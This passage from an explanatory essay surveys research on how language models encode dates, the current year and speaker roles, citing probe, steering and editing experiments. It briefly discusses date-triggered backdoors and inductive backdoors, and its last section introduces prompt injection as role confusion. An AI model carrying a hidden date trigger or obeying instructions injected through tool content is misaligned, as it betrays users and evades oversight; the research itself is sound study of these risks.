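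The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual names. The probes' score on new items is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the dates. A probe that always guesses the average date scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Dated items | Number | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | R², 70B model, small neural network as probe |
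|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of historical figures, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Releases of songs, films and books, 1950 to 2020 | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| *New York Times* headlines, 2010 to 2020 | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. On the largest model, the nonlinear probe was almost no more accurate than the linear one. If the headlines were spread evenly over their eleven years, a probe with an R² of 0.746 would still typically miss by about a year and a half.

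### Who puts the decades in order?

A model could produce these scores without a timeline. Suppose it has a separate feature for each decade, in no particular order. The probe could learn from its training data to count one feature as 1965 and another as 1975, then add them up, so the order would exist only in the probe.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether models represent time in order or as separate features for each decade. They removed an entire century, decade or year from the probe's training data and tested the probe on that period. A probe built from separate decade features would have no date to assign to a decade it had never seen. Their error measure was how often other items' predictions fell closer to an item's true date than its own prediction did, which would be half the time if the probe guessed. In the largest model, removing the period raised the error from 0.115 to 0.119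 for historical figures, from 0.105 to 0.122 for songs, films and books, and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. The error more than doubled when they did the same with countries and location, so the case for an ordered representation is better for time than for space. They still call the evidence weak, because the model could have overlapping features that don't follow the boundaries of decades.

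They also left whole types of item out of the training data, for example by training the probe on songs and films and testing it on books. This made no difference for historical figures, but for entertainment the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still put the unfamiliar items in roughly the right order, so the extra error seems to come from a wrong offset between types.

Neither test rules out that the probe picks up clues that correlate with a date rather than the date itself. One headline in the data describes socially distanced pilgrims, a topic that places it in 2020. People's names also go in and out of fashion. A direction that tracks how modern something sounds would put most items in the right order, and it would still work for a missing decade because fashions change gradually.

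Gurnee and Tegmark warned that a model may not use a date that a probe can read. They searched for single neurons, units in a model's MLP layers, whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. One of these "time neurons" in the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They then gave the model prompts about a famous song, film and book, each ending with "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron at a range of values. The predicted decade changed in all three cases.

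This was a small experiment, and the neuron affects more than dates. When it was set to zero on Wikipedia articles, only two of the ten predictions that worsened most were digits of a year. Most of the others were words in song and album titles. The model may use a song's period to guess its title, or the neuron may partly respond to pop music.

### Dates written in numbers

A model has to recall from its weights when Dante died, but it can read "12 March 2026" directly from the prompt. Interpreting a written date still takes some work, because the program that divides text into tokens often splits dates in odd places. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, give the example of "10271606", meaning 27 October 1606. Llama 3 receives it as "102", "716" and "06", so no token matches the day (27), the month (10) or the year (1606). Qwen models receive eight single digits.

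To find out where a model reassembles the pieces of a date, they asked four Qwen models whether two dates in different formats were the same day. At each layer they trained a probe to distinguish matching from non-matching pairs, and noted the first layer where it reached 80% accuracy. For dates between 1600 and 2010, the smallest model reached this point halfway through its layers and the largest after 14% of them. They concluded that larger models reassemble dates earlier.

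Their results for 2010 to 2025 don't fit this conclusion. The smallest model never reached 80%, and the other three reached it at 57%, 58% and 61% of their depth, with the largest model last. The paper attributes this to the tokeniser splitting the prefix "20" unevenly, which is odd for a tokeniser that produces single digits. Alternatively, the probe may detect matching digits. Two random dates from four centuries usually differ in their century or decade, while two dates from 2010 to 2025 share at least "20" and need a closer comparison. This would also explain why dates from 2025 to 2599, which span centuries too, gave the same layers as the older dates. In any case, recognising that two strings name the same day doesn't require placing that day on a timeline.

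In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) asked whether models with a more orderly timeline reason better about dates. They translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa and wrote the dates in four formats, which gave 15,000 questions. The questions involve adding and subtracting dates, converting time zones, and deciding which of two events came first. For each model and language, they measured *temporal linearity*, the R² of a linear probe that predicts the year, month or day from the activations.

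Across models, linearity correlated with accuracy in English (0.77) and Chinese (0.75), less so in German (0.44) and Arabic (0.34), and hardly at all in Hausa (0.10). The year was usually the most informative part of the date. Correlations for months and days were weaker and varied by language. How much the tokeniser broke up dates predicted errors in date arithmetic almost perfectly in Hausa (a correlation of −0.97), but only weakly in English (−0.17).

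A regression over 285,000 answers showed the same pattern. In English, German and Chinese, linearity predicted accuracy, with a coefficient of 0.087 per standard deviation, and the splitting of dates hardly mattered. In Arabic and Hausa, splitting was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of −0.126. One interpretation is that an orderly timeline helps a model only when dates are not split.

These results confirm, in newer models and more languages, that a linear probe can read years, and they link this to behaviour. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. A better-trained model could easily have both a more orderly year axis and better arithmetic without using the axis for the arithmetic. Two languages are also too few to represent all languages with little training text.

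### A timeline with uneven spacing

A model that orders years internally may still space them unevenly. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524, using a million pairs per model. Larger models tended to rate two distant years as more alike than two recent years the same number of years apart. This resembles the Weber–Fechner law, under which people notice proportional rather than absolute differences. For example, one extra candle is obvious next to two candles but not next to a hundred.

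To describe the pattern, they measured each year's distance from a reference year *R*. For two years *i* and *j* on the same side of *R*, the predicted distance is

d(i, j) = | log |R − i| − log |R − j| |.

With *R* = 2025, the distance between 2000 and 2010 is log 25 − log 15, or about 0.51. The distance between 1600 and 1610 is log 425 − log 415, or about 0.024, so the more recent decade is about 21 times as long on this scale. For years on opposite sides of *R*, the formula adds the two logarithms instead of subtracting them.

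This formula explained 58% of the variance in the ratings of the largest Llama model, compared with 49% for a plain logarithm of the year, which has no reference point. But it was the best fit of three candidates in only six of the 12 models. The third candidate, which counts the digits that must change to turn one year into the other, fit best in two. In a control task that called the same figures "numbers" instead of "years", the formula with the reference year was still the best fit for GPT-4o, so its advantage in that model may have little to do with time.

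Li and colleagues set the reference year to 2025 themselves rather than estimating it from the ratings, so it doesn't show what year a model treats as the present. They did find that five models had a fairly clear region where they rated neighbouring years as least alike, at points between 2010 and 2024. The texts could produce this pattern without any sense of the present, because people write much more about what set 2010 apart from 2015 than about what set 1610 apart from 1615 or will set 2410 apart from 2415. Li and colleagues found similar compression in embedding models, which convert texts into vectors so that software can compare their meanings.

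Uneven spacing would explain another of Gurnee and Tegmark's results. When they restricted the probe to the main directions in which activations vary, it needed far fewer directions to recover the order of dates than to recover the dates themselves. The model may order events on its own scale, which the probe then has to convert into calendar years.

### Parts of the model that respond to "In 2004"

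The evidence for use is stronger for facts that change over time, such as who is president. Each layer of a model runs several attention operations side by side, called *heads*, and each can fetch different information from earlier tokens. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, searched for heads that help with questions such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was". They scored each connection in the network by how much the log probability of the right answer fell when they set the connection to zero:

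score = log P(answer | whole network) − log P(answer | network without the connection).

A few attention heads, named *temporal heads*, were important for almost all facts tied to a year but not for unchanging facts, such as the number of sides of a triangle. These heads were then switched off.

| Model | Facts tied to a year, before and after | Unchanging facts, before and after | General questions, before and after |
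|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B (two heads) | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B (one head) | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini (one head) | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The first two pairs of numbers are the average probability of the right answer, in per cent, and the last pair are scores for answers to trivia questions. The damage is selective, as expected if these heads carry dates. But the models keep about three quarters to nine tenths of their performance on facts tied to a year, so other parts must also help recall these facts. Park and colleagues found several "backup" heads that appear in a smaller share of the cases.

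The temporal heads also contributed, though less strongly, when the prompt identified the year by an event ("In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens") instead of a number ("In 2004"). Park and colleagues also copied a head's output from prompts that a model answered correctly, such as one about South Korea in 2009, and added it to a prompt that the model got wrong. This changed one answer about the president of Russia from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the correct answer for the year in the prompt. If a head's output on a question about South Korea can correct an answer about Russia, it probably carries the year and not a president's name. A more demanding test would add the output for 2004 to a question about 2009 and check whether the model names the president of 2004.

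These results don't require a timeline. A model could find the right president by treating "2004" as a label, without representing that 2004 comes before 2009. However, with the heads switched off, the models made more errors around the years when the presidency changed hands. This suggests some order, since one would expect such errors if neighbouring years had similar representations. With unordered labels, a model should confuse 2007 with 1999 as often as with 2008.

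### Date or style?

An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, tried to move a model along a historical axis. They divided English into Old (450 to 1150), Middle (1150 to 1500), Early Modern (1500 to 1700) and Modern, and did the same for Chinese. They instructed a model to write as if it lived in one of these periods, averaged its activations, and subtracted the average for Modern. In their main method they mixed in activations from genuine historical texts and drew a smooth curve through the results, so that they could also steer towards points between the periods. While the model was generating text, they added

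λ ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

to its activation *h*, where *v* is the vector for the period, ‖h‖ is the length of *h*, and λ is between 0.05 and 0.15. The push is therefore always a fixed fraction of the activation's own size.

Steering changed the model's answers as intended. When An and colleagues steered it towards Early Modern English and asked how to live a good life, its answer began "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". Steering also generally made the model better at predicting historical texts from the matching period, including texts not used to compute the vectors.

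An axis of spelling and grammar would explain both results. A better test of whether the model represents the date is whether it avoids mentioning things that didn't exist yet. An and colleagues found that 26% of the people, places and objects in the steered answers came from after the target period for the main model, Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 34% for a simpler version without the historical texts or the curve. The results varied widely from answer to answer, and for Llama and Gemma the simpler version did better. This makes it doubtful that the curve captures something general about how models represent history, especially since one can always draw a smooth line through the averages of only four periods.

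A model might avoid anachronisms as a side effect of imitating a period's style. Texts in Old English never mention telephones, so a model that imitates them is unlikely to mention telephones even if it doesn't represent when the telephone was invented. To separate style from a representation of time, An and colleagues collected passages with the same meaning in the language of different periods, found the main directions in which the model's activations on them differed, and erased these directions from the steering vector.

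If the axis were only style, the vector left after removing style should no longer suppress anachronisms. In Qwen, it suppressed them slightly better on average than the original vector, reducing their share from 19% to 17% in this test. But the share rose for the oldest period, and in Gemma removing style generally made the results worse. An and colleagues conclude that in current models the representation of "when" is inseparable from "how". Even the good result for Qwen is hard to interpret, because the procedure removes only the main linear directions of style, so the remaining vector may still include some style.

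Texts whose date and style don't match could settle this, such as a modern historian's plain account of the Norman Conquest or a 2020 novel in imitation Elizabethan English. They would also separate the date when someone wrote a text, such as Mr Novak's letter, from the date of the events in it, such as the December storm. The historical axis combines these two dates.

### Good order, unreliable answers

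Even if a model has an ordered timeline, it may not apply that timeline reliably to a particular fact. Ammar Khodja and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested this with a dataset called TimeStress. It pairs past facts that held for a limited period with dates inside and outside that period, and the model should favour the dates inside it. They varied the wrong dates' precision and distance from the right period. The best of 18 models separated right from wrong dates perfectly for only 11% of the facts.

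Getting every comparison right is a strict standard, and the errors were rare. A model with an independent 98% chance of getting each of a hundred comparisons right would get all hundred right for only about 13% of facts. The result is compatible with a timeline that is right on average. But people wouldn't make some of the errors. Someone who knows when a president took office and left it can rule out every date outside that period at once. A model that used a start date, an end date and a single comparison should do the same. Scattered errors suggest that the model relies at least partly on separate associations between a fact and particular dates, or that it has a timeline but doesn't always use it.

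Dates clearly pass the readout test. They do fairly well on rewording, since probes work on periods and some types of item they weren't trained on. But they are sensitive to irrelevant context: Gurnee and Tegmark's probes lost accuracy when ten random tokens preceded a name. Nobody has fully separated date from style, either. Dates partly pass the intervention test. The time neuron, the temporal heads and the historical axis all affect what models produce, but the experiments used different models and different notions of date, and none of them shows that the direction a probe reads is the one the model uses to reason about time.

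Shared use is largely untested. To demonstrate it, a single intervention on, say, the year of a film's release would also have to change the model's answers about how old the film is and whether it came out before another one. The case for recombination rests mostly on the example of South Korea and Russia. Models probably represent the dates of many things explicitly, at least roughly, but the evidence that they use one timeline for every purpose is much weaker.

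Dante's death in 1321 has the same date in every conversation, so a model's weights can store it, and a probe can find it in the activation for his name. But the present date depends on when someone is using the model, so a timeline doesn't include it. From a complete timeline, a model could work out that Mr Novak's promised repayment in May 2023 comes after the storm and before March 2026. It couldn't work out which of these dates is the present, or therefore whether the money is overdue.

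## Does a model hold a single answer to the question of what year it is?

Researchers can find out which year a model treats as the present by asking it or by checking which verb tense it uses with a given year. "In 2023 there was" puts 2023 in the past, while "In 2023 there will be" puts it in the future. The two methods often give nearly the same year, but van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues showed in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) that models learn the two answers at different points in training, and that researchers can change either one without changing the other.

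### Two definitions

The *associative current year* comes from prompts of the form "In [year] there". It is the first year *y* in a chosen range for which

P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there").

Present and future forms count together because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". These five words are enough for the test because they received, on average, over 90% of the probability in every base model that van Adrichem and colleagues examined.

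A model's *declarative current year* is the year it gives when asked what year it is. The answer can depend on the wording, so the answers to ten prompts are averaged and rounded. Instruction-tuned models get questions such as "As of today, what is the year?", while base models get text to continue, such as "Today, the year is".

Suppose a model gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

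| Year in the prompt | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 2022 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 2024 | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The model's associative year is 2023, the first year in which the right-hand column is larger. If it answers "2023" to eight of the ten questions and "2021" to two, the average is 2022.6 and its declarative year is also 2023. This agreement doesn't show that the model used one state to produce both.

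### When each year appears in training

In 13 base models, the associative year differed from the end date of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. An older method, which finds the month whose version of Wikipedia articles the model predicts best, had an average error of 2.71 years on the same models. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the error of the verb test to 0.75 years. Over half of the remaining error came from one model, OLMo2-7B, whose verbs then didn't switch until January 2029.

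The associative year was right for four models, a year late for one, and one or two years early for the other eight. An early switch makes sense if the verbs reflect the balance of all the training texts rather than the date of the newest ones. People tend to write about 2022 in the future tense before it arrives and in the past tense afterward. If the training data end in 2023, past-tense sentences about 2022 have had little time to accumulate and may not yet outnumber the rest.

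Van Adrichem and colleagues could check this kind of explanation on the OLMo2 models because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their training data. They counted how often each tense directly follows "In [year] there" in a sample of the data. OLMo2 models are trained first on general web text and then on a smaller, curated collection. In the web text, the more common tense switched from past to future at 2020, and after training on it, the two models switched tense at 2021 and 2022. In the curated collection, the more common tense switched at 2024, and the models' switch points moved to 2023 and 2024. Later training hardly changed the associative year.

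The declarative year changed differently during training. At the end of its training as a base model, the one-billion-weight version of OLMo2 gave answers that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts, and assigned them a probability of only about 6%. After *supervised fine-tuning* on example requests and responses, both OLMo2 models answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with average probabilities of 60% and 52.5%.

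The scattered answers don't show that a base model lacks a representation of the present. One of the ten openings was "Write a story. Story: The year is", and a story can take place in any year. Even "Today, the year is" could come from a text written in 1998. A base model should therefore spread its answer over many years, whatever else it represents. Fine-tuning trains the model to treat the text it is producing as a reply that an assistant gives today.

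Van Adrichem and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate the effects of fine-tuning. In one, they removed every training example that contained a number of 1000 or more, about a quarter of the data. The resulting model gave a year in reply to nine of the ten prompts, always 2021, but with an average probability of only 19%. Training on how to answer requests was therefore enough to make the answer consistent, but the model needed examples containing years to answer 2023. In the other experiment, they added a fixed number to every year in the examples. When they added 18, the model answered 2041.

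### A direction that changes the tense

To find out how OLMo2-7B gets from a year to a tense, van Adrichem and colleagues looked for a single direction using distributed alignment search, the method that learns which part of an activation to swap. If they copy the part of the activation along this direction from a run on "In 2040, there" into a run on "In 1960, there", the model should continue the sentence about 1960 with a future verb.

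They found such a direction in layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year (OLMo2 splits "2002" into "200" and "2"). A random direction gave the predicted tense in 14% of pairs, exactly the share in which both years take the same tense anyway. The search scored 0% on a network with random weights, so it wasn't just finding a mapping that would fit any model. Knockouts pointed to the same place. The tense changed most when they disabled parts of the early layers at the year's tokens, or parts of the late layers at the final word.

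The model uses information in the direction to choose a tense, but that information may be much cruder than a date. The years in this experiment ranged from 1000 to 4000. A state that distinguished only numbers beginning with 1 from numbers beginning with 2 or 3 would give the right tense for every year except those from 2000 to about 2023, which make up less than 1% of the range. The high scores are therefore weak evidence about how the model handles years around the present, where it would need to know what year it is.

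The direction also works with numbers that aren't dates. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran the model on sums such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is" and copied the last number's component along the direction into a sentence about a year. This produced the predicted tense every time in layers 1 to 4, 91% of the time in layer 8, 72% in layer 16 and 35% in layer 20. They suggest that the state becomes specific to dates in later layers.

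Another of their controls casts doubt on whether the later state is specific to dates. They repeated the original experiment in capital letters ("IN 1960 THERE"), where the number is clearly a year. The success rate still fell, to 51% in layer 16 and 39% in layer 20. If the state were specific to dates, real years in capitals should have done much better than numbers in sums, but in layer 16 they did worse. The comparison isn't perfect, because capitals also change the words the model has to produce. The simplest reading is that the swap gradually stops working at this token for anything that differs from the original sentences.

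### No fixed place for the declarative year

For the declarative year, van Adrichem and colleagues disabled parts of OLMo2-7B while it answered four prompts: "What is the current year?", "What is the date today?", "Current year:" and "Date today:". They put examples before each prompt so that the model would reply with a year, and measured how much disabling each part changed the model's preference for the year's first three digits, such as "202".

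The places that mattered were consistent within each kind of prompt but differed between kinds. The first token was often the most influential, even when it had nothing to do with time. Attention heads tend to put a lot of weight on the first token of any text, so disabling it disrupts the model's processing in general.

The two tasks may differ in mechanism partly because only the verb task's prompts contain a year. Given "In 1960 there", the model has to carry information from the year to the verb. The answer to "What is the current year?" has to come from the weights, and there is no obvious token at which to look for it. The knockouts could also miss a state that the model keeps in several copies. But they make it unlikely that the model reads the present year from one shared place in both tasks, since knockouts in the verb task pointed to the year's tokens, which the questions don't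 have.

### Telling a model that it is another year

If a model had a single state for the present year, changing that state should change both its answers about what year it is and the tense of its verbs. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to change both together in versions of the smaller OLMo2 model.

The simplest way to tell a model the year is through a *system prompt*, the text that a developer places before a conversation, like the date line above Marta's message. Researchers gave the model the system prompt "The current year is [target year]" for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version that had seen system prompts with the year during fine-tuning stated the target year in 94.6% of cases, but its verbs switched tense at that year in only 1.7%. For a version without this training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. Whatever year the prompt named, the verbs switched tense between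 2019 and 2030.

They also used the models fine-tuned on examples with shifted years, and two methods that edit a model's weights directly. One method rewrites a single stored fact, here the current year. The other rewrites many at once, here the links between particular years and tenses. In each cell below, the first number is the model's answer for the current year, and the second is the year at which its verbs switch tense.

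| Target year | System prompt, with preparation | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Editing the stated year | Editing the links to tenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
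| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The best evidence that the years are separate is that each of the two kinds of editing moved its own year close to the target and left the other near 2022. If only one kind had worked, the reason might have been that one year is harder to change.

Fine-tuning on shifted years seems to make the year at which a model stops using the past tense later by a few decades, but never earlier. This fits the idea that the model's choice of tense depends on how often each year appeared with each tense in its training data. That data contains many past-tense sentences about 2010, which a few years' worth of altered examples can't outweigh, but little about 2040, so the same examples can change the tense used for that year.

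The associative year overstates even the forward movement, because it records only the first year in which the model finds future verbs more likely than past ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues also report the average of −ln P(correct tense) over all years from 1900 to 2250, where lower is better. A model that always gave both tenses equal probability would score 0.69. Fine-tuning on shifted years with a target of 2041 moved the switch to 2040 but scored 1.24, and with a target of 2058 it scored 1.52. Both scores are worse than 0.69, probably because the models went back to the past tense for many years after the switch. Editing the links to tenses scored between 0.00 and 0.10.

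### Larger models

Nine more models and the larger OLMo2 received the same system prompts. The table lists some of them, with the share of the 351 target years each matched exactly.

| Model | States the target year | Verbs switch at the target year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
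| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The largest Qwen model switched verb tense at the target year for 187 different years. This can't be an accident, so the date in the prompt does affect that model's tense, at least much of the time. Size alone doesn't explain the result, since the Qwen model with 9 billion weights did worse than the one with 2 billion. The declarative year isn't always easier to change than the year implied by the verbs. For two models in the table, the verbs matched the target year more often than the answers did, although this may be because a single odd answer among the ten can skew the average.

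Counting only exact matches can also understate how well a model applies the date in the prompt. If the prompt says that it is 1990, "In 1990 there was a storm" is still correct English, because the storm may have been in January. A model that applied the date correctly could therefore switch to future verbs at 1991 and score zero. This doesn't explain the score of the small OLMo2 model, which kept switching tense near the 2020s throughout. For other models, a low percentage could mean either that the model didn't use the date or that it switched one year late.

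Models might also treat the sentence as somebody else's. An assistant completing "In 1960 there" could reasonably take it as a line from an unknown text, in which case the verb tense would depend on that text's present. A better test for Marta's purposes would be to ask for advice that depends on the date and look at the verbs in the reply.

### Does a link from year to tense amount to a "now"?

There are two simple ways for a model to choose the tense. It could compare the year with a state for the present:

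tense = past if YEAR < NOW, otherwise future.

Or the model could choose the tense directly from the year, by associating "was" with 1960 and "will" with 2040. The algorithm that van Adrichem and colleagues tested by swapping activations has only two variables, the year and the tense. Replacing 1960 with 2040 should change the verb either way, so we can't determine from the swaps whether the model represents the present at all.

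For most years, a model can choose the right tense without holding a single answer to what year it is. Almost everyone who wrote "In 1960 there" and is still read today wrote it after 1960, so "was" is a good guess whichever year in living memory is taken as the present. More generally, a table of how often each verb follows each year in the training data doesn't include the present year, yet it switches tense within a year or two of where the models do.

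But a bare table of years and tenses can't explain everything. The single-direction experiment included sentences about years up to 4000 that the model had completed with the right tense. Few texts can describe what there will be in 3127, so the model must be treating it like other large numbers. The edits to the links between years and tenses also affected years they weren't trained on. Each edit was trained on only 80% of the years between the old and new switch points, which left out about 40 years when the target was 2223. Since the associative year is the first for which the model favors future verbs, a value of 2223 means that every earlier year had moved to the past tense, including those 40.

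So neighbouring years seem to share some internal mechanisms, and the weights fix a boundary somewhere between years that take "was" and years that take "will", which could be called the model's default present. In Kaplan's terms, "now" refers to a different time in each context, but this boundary barely moves when the context changes. In the small OLMo2 model it is nearly constant, although Marta's conversation requires it to vary with the context.

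A direct test would keep the year mentioned in a sentence fixed and vary when the text was written. "In 2010 there" should continue with "will" in a newspaper article from 2005 and with "was" in one from 2020. If a model represents the present, some internal state should differ between the two articles, and swapping it should change the verb that the model predicts. Swapping the same state in a chat should also change the year the model states. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention a similar case in passing. After "In 2030, they said that in 2027 there", the right verb is "were" whatever year it is now, so a fixed link from 2027 to "will" gives the wrong answer.

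### Events without a year

A model with a timeline and a present should also be able to combine them to work out that the Snowden revelations are in the past and the Los Angeles Olympics in the future, even when the prompt doesn't mention 2013 or 2028. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried 29 prompts such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there" on OLMo2 models whose training data end in 2023. The models favoured the past tense for every event, including those still to come. The ordered dates that a probe can read from event names apparently don't affect the choice of tense here, though people may use "during" followed by a named event mostly when writing about the past.

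The models' answers to questions about the latest holder of a title didn't fit a single current year either. When the base models completed sentences such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of", they gave an answer that was right for 2023 only 4% of the time and an older answer 81% of the time. The fine-tuned models declined to answer more than half of the questions.

There is also some evidence that models distinguish past events from future ones. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues reported that linear probes could tell news headlines published before a model's training cutoff from later ones. They studied this because a model can be trained to behave differently depending on the date it infers. However, such a probe could be detecting only whether the model is familiar with the people and events in a headline, and a forgotten event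 from 1994 would be unfamiliar too.

This familiarity is easier to study in models trained only on old texts, because researchers can choose the date at which the training data ends. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model called TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They gave it and similar models descriptions of 2,344 events up to 2025, each followed by the year, and measured how improbable the descriptions were under each model. This improbability was roughly level for earlier events, began to rise around each model's cutoff and stayed higher afterwards. It stayed flat for Llama 3.1, whose training data covers the whole period.

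The low probability that TypewriterLM assigns to text about the moon landing doesn't mean that it places the event in the future. The year itself lowers the probability, because numbers like 1969 are rare in books from before 1913. Unfamiliarity is also a poor sign that an event is in the future. The best version of TypewriterLM could correctly explain and date only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, so if it treated every unfamiliar event as still to come, it would place most of those events in the future.

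### Writing from a chosen date

A model whose training data ends in 1913 or 1930 may not have a clear historical present, because its training texts come from many different years. "Now" means 1840 in one text and 1905 in another.

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can write as if from a particular time. Their 866 questions draw on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, and each describes the writer the model should imitate, such as an Indian historian in 1922. They scored some models by the probability they gave the authentic answer compared with wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion weights and was trained only on text written before 1931, did best on this measure. On questions about missing phrases and sentences, it chose the authentic answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same size trained on web text.

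When the models had to write their own answers, the ranking reversed. The best version of Talkie-1930 scored 32.9 out of 100 on passages in the manner of a given writer, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.7 and 71.4. A separate model estimated each answer's date from its style. Talkie-1930's answers sounded 12.6 years too modern on average, compared with 4.0 years for GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-6 Astra was trained on a century of later text. Underwood and colleagues note that training only on old texts doesn't guarantee that a model learns the differences among them. They also cite the historian Benjamin Breen's view that such training doesn't necessarily produce a coherent historical vantage point.

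The description of the writer matters. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 descriptions that belonged to other questions, its score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 on written passages and from 93.1 to 85.9 on knowledge and inference. A date in the prompt can therefore affect much more than the year a large commercial model states. However, the measure of date is a measure of style, and the models exaggerate style. Characters in their nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels of the period wouldn't.

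Imitating a writer of 1884 also differs from taking 1884 to be the present. If Marta asks her assistant to draft a letter in the style of a Victorian solicitor, it should still use March 2026 as the current date when it calculates how many months have passed since May 2023. To do this, it has to track the date of the conversation separately from the date of the text it is writing. *Chronologic* doesn't require models to handle both dates at once.

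### A period inferred from bird names

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) found that models fine-tuned on outdated bird names began to answer other questions as if they were living in the nineteenth century. Training on one topic changed the answers on many others, which looks more like the effect of a single variable than anything in the experiments with verbs.

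Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, studied the same effect on a larger scale, as one of eight unexpected results of fine-tuning. They tested for it with 81 prompts. Nine ask what year it is, and the other 72 ask about the date, current events, whether the model is a chatbot, or everyday matters such as where most people buy their food. Before fine-tuning, their main model, a Qwen with 1.7 billion weights, never answered as someone from the past. After fine-tuning on some training sets, it sometimes did. Of those training sets, 85% had the same effect on all five other models they tried, which came from two families and had up to 14 billion weights. Across all eight effects, the figure was 72%.

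The effect carries over to other models too often to depend on an accident in one model's weights. The models have probably all learned from their training texts that certain words, attitudes and facts belong to the same period, so pushing them towards some of these also pushes them towards others.

It is less clear how complete the change is. A training set could count as successful even if as few as three of the 81 answers showed any sign of the past, and none of the three had to be about the year. Ye and colleagues describe the effects as often modest, and some disappeared when they fine-tuned a model on the same data again. Most of their training sets also changed the model's behaviour in more than one of the eight ways.

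A change of character would explain the answers as well as a change of date would. The model may say that it buys bread from a baker's cart, has never heard of chatbots and lives in 1850 because it is imitating a nineteenth-century person, without using any state for the year. The verb test could help distinguish these explanations. If the fine-tuning moved a general state for the present to 1850, the model should continue "In 1900 there" with "will". If the model is only imitating a Victorian in its replies, it may say that the year is 1850 and still write "In 1900 there was".

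## How does a model tell whose words it is reading?

Nearly all chats label who is speaking, though many never mention the date. Chat software joins a conversation into one string of tokens and marks its parts with role tags. There are tags for the system, the user, the assistant and tools, and recent models usually have another for the reasoning that the assistant writes before a reply. The tags also indicate how much authority a passage has. The model should prioritize instructions in the system prompt over the user's, and it should treat a web page fetched by a tool as information rather than as instructions.

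A model could often identify the source of a passage without its role tag. Users ask short questions, while reasoning is full of fragments such as "Must keep it short". The system prompt nearly always comes first. Sometimes the text names its author, as when Marta writes that Mr Novak sent her a letter. In ordinary training chats, the tag, style and position all indicate the same source, so a model can predict the next token well by relying on any of them.

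The tag isn't always the best clue, either, because it records who sent a passage, not who wrote it. A model has to use what Marta says about the letter, or the letter's style, to work out that Mr Novak wrote the sentences she copied. But it should use the tag to decide whose instructions to follow.

### A probe trained only on tags

A probe trained on ordinary chats might detect writing style instead of who is speaking. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, avoided this by training their probe on 250 non-conversational passages from the web, with a copy of each placed inside every role's tags. Since the words were the same under every tag, the probe could only learn how the tags changed the activations of the words between them. It never received the activations of the tags themselves, and filler text kept it from using a passage's position.

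For each token, the probe gives a probability for every role. Ye and colleagues first tried it on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using a short conversation about growing tomatoes. They tested three versions of the conversation: one with the correct tags, one with no tags and one with everything inside the user's tags. The table shows the average probability the probe gave to each passage's original role.

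| Part of the conversation | Correct tags | No tags | Everything tagged as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The user's questions | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| The assistant's replies | 96% | 92% | 92% |

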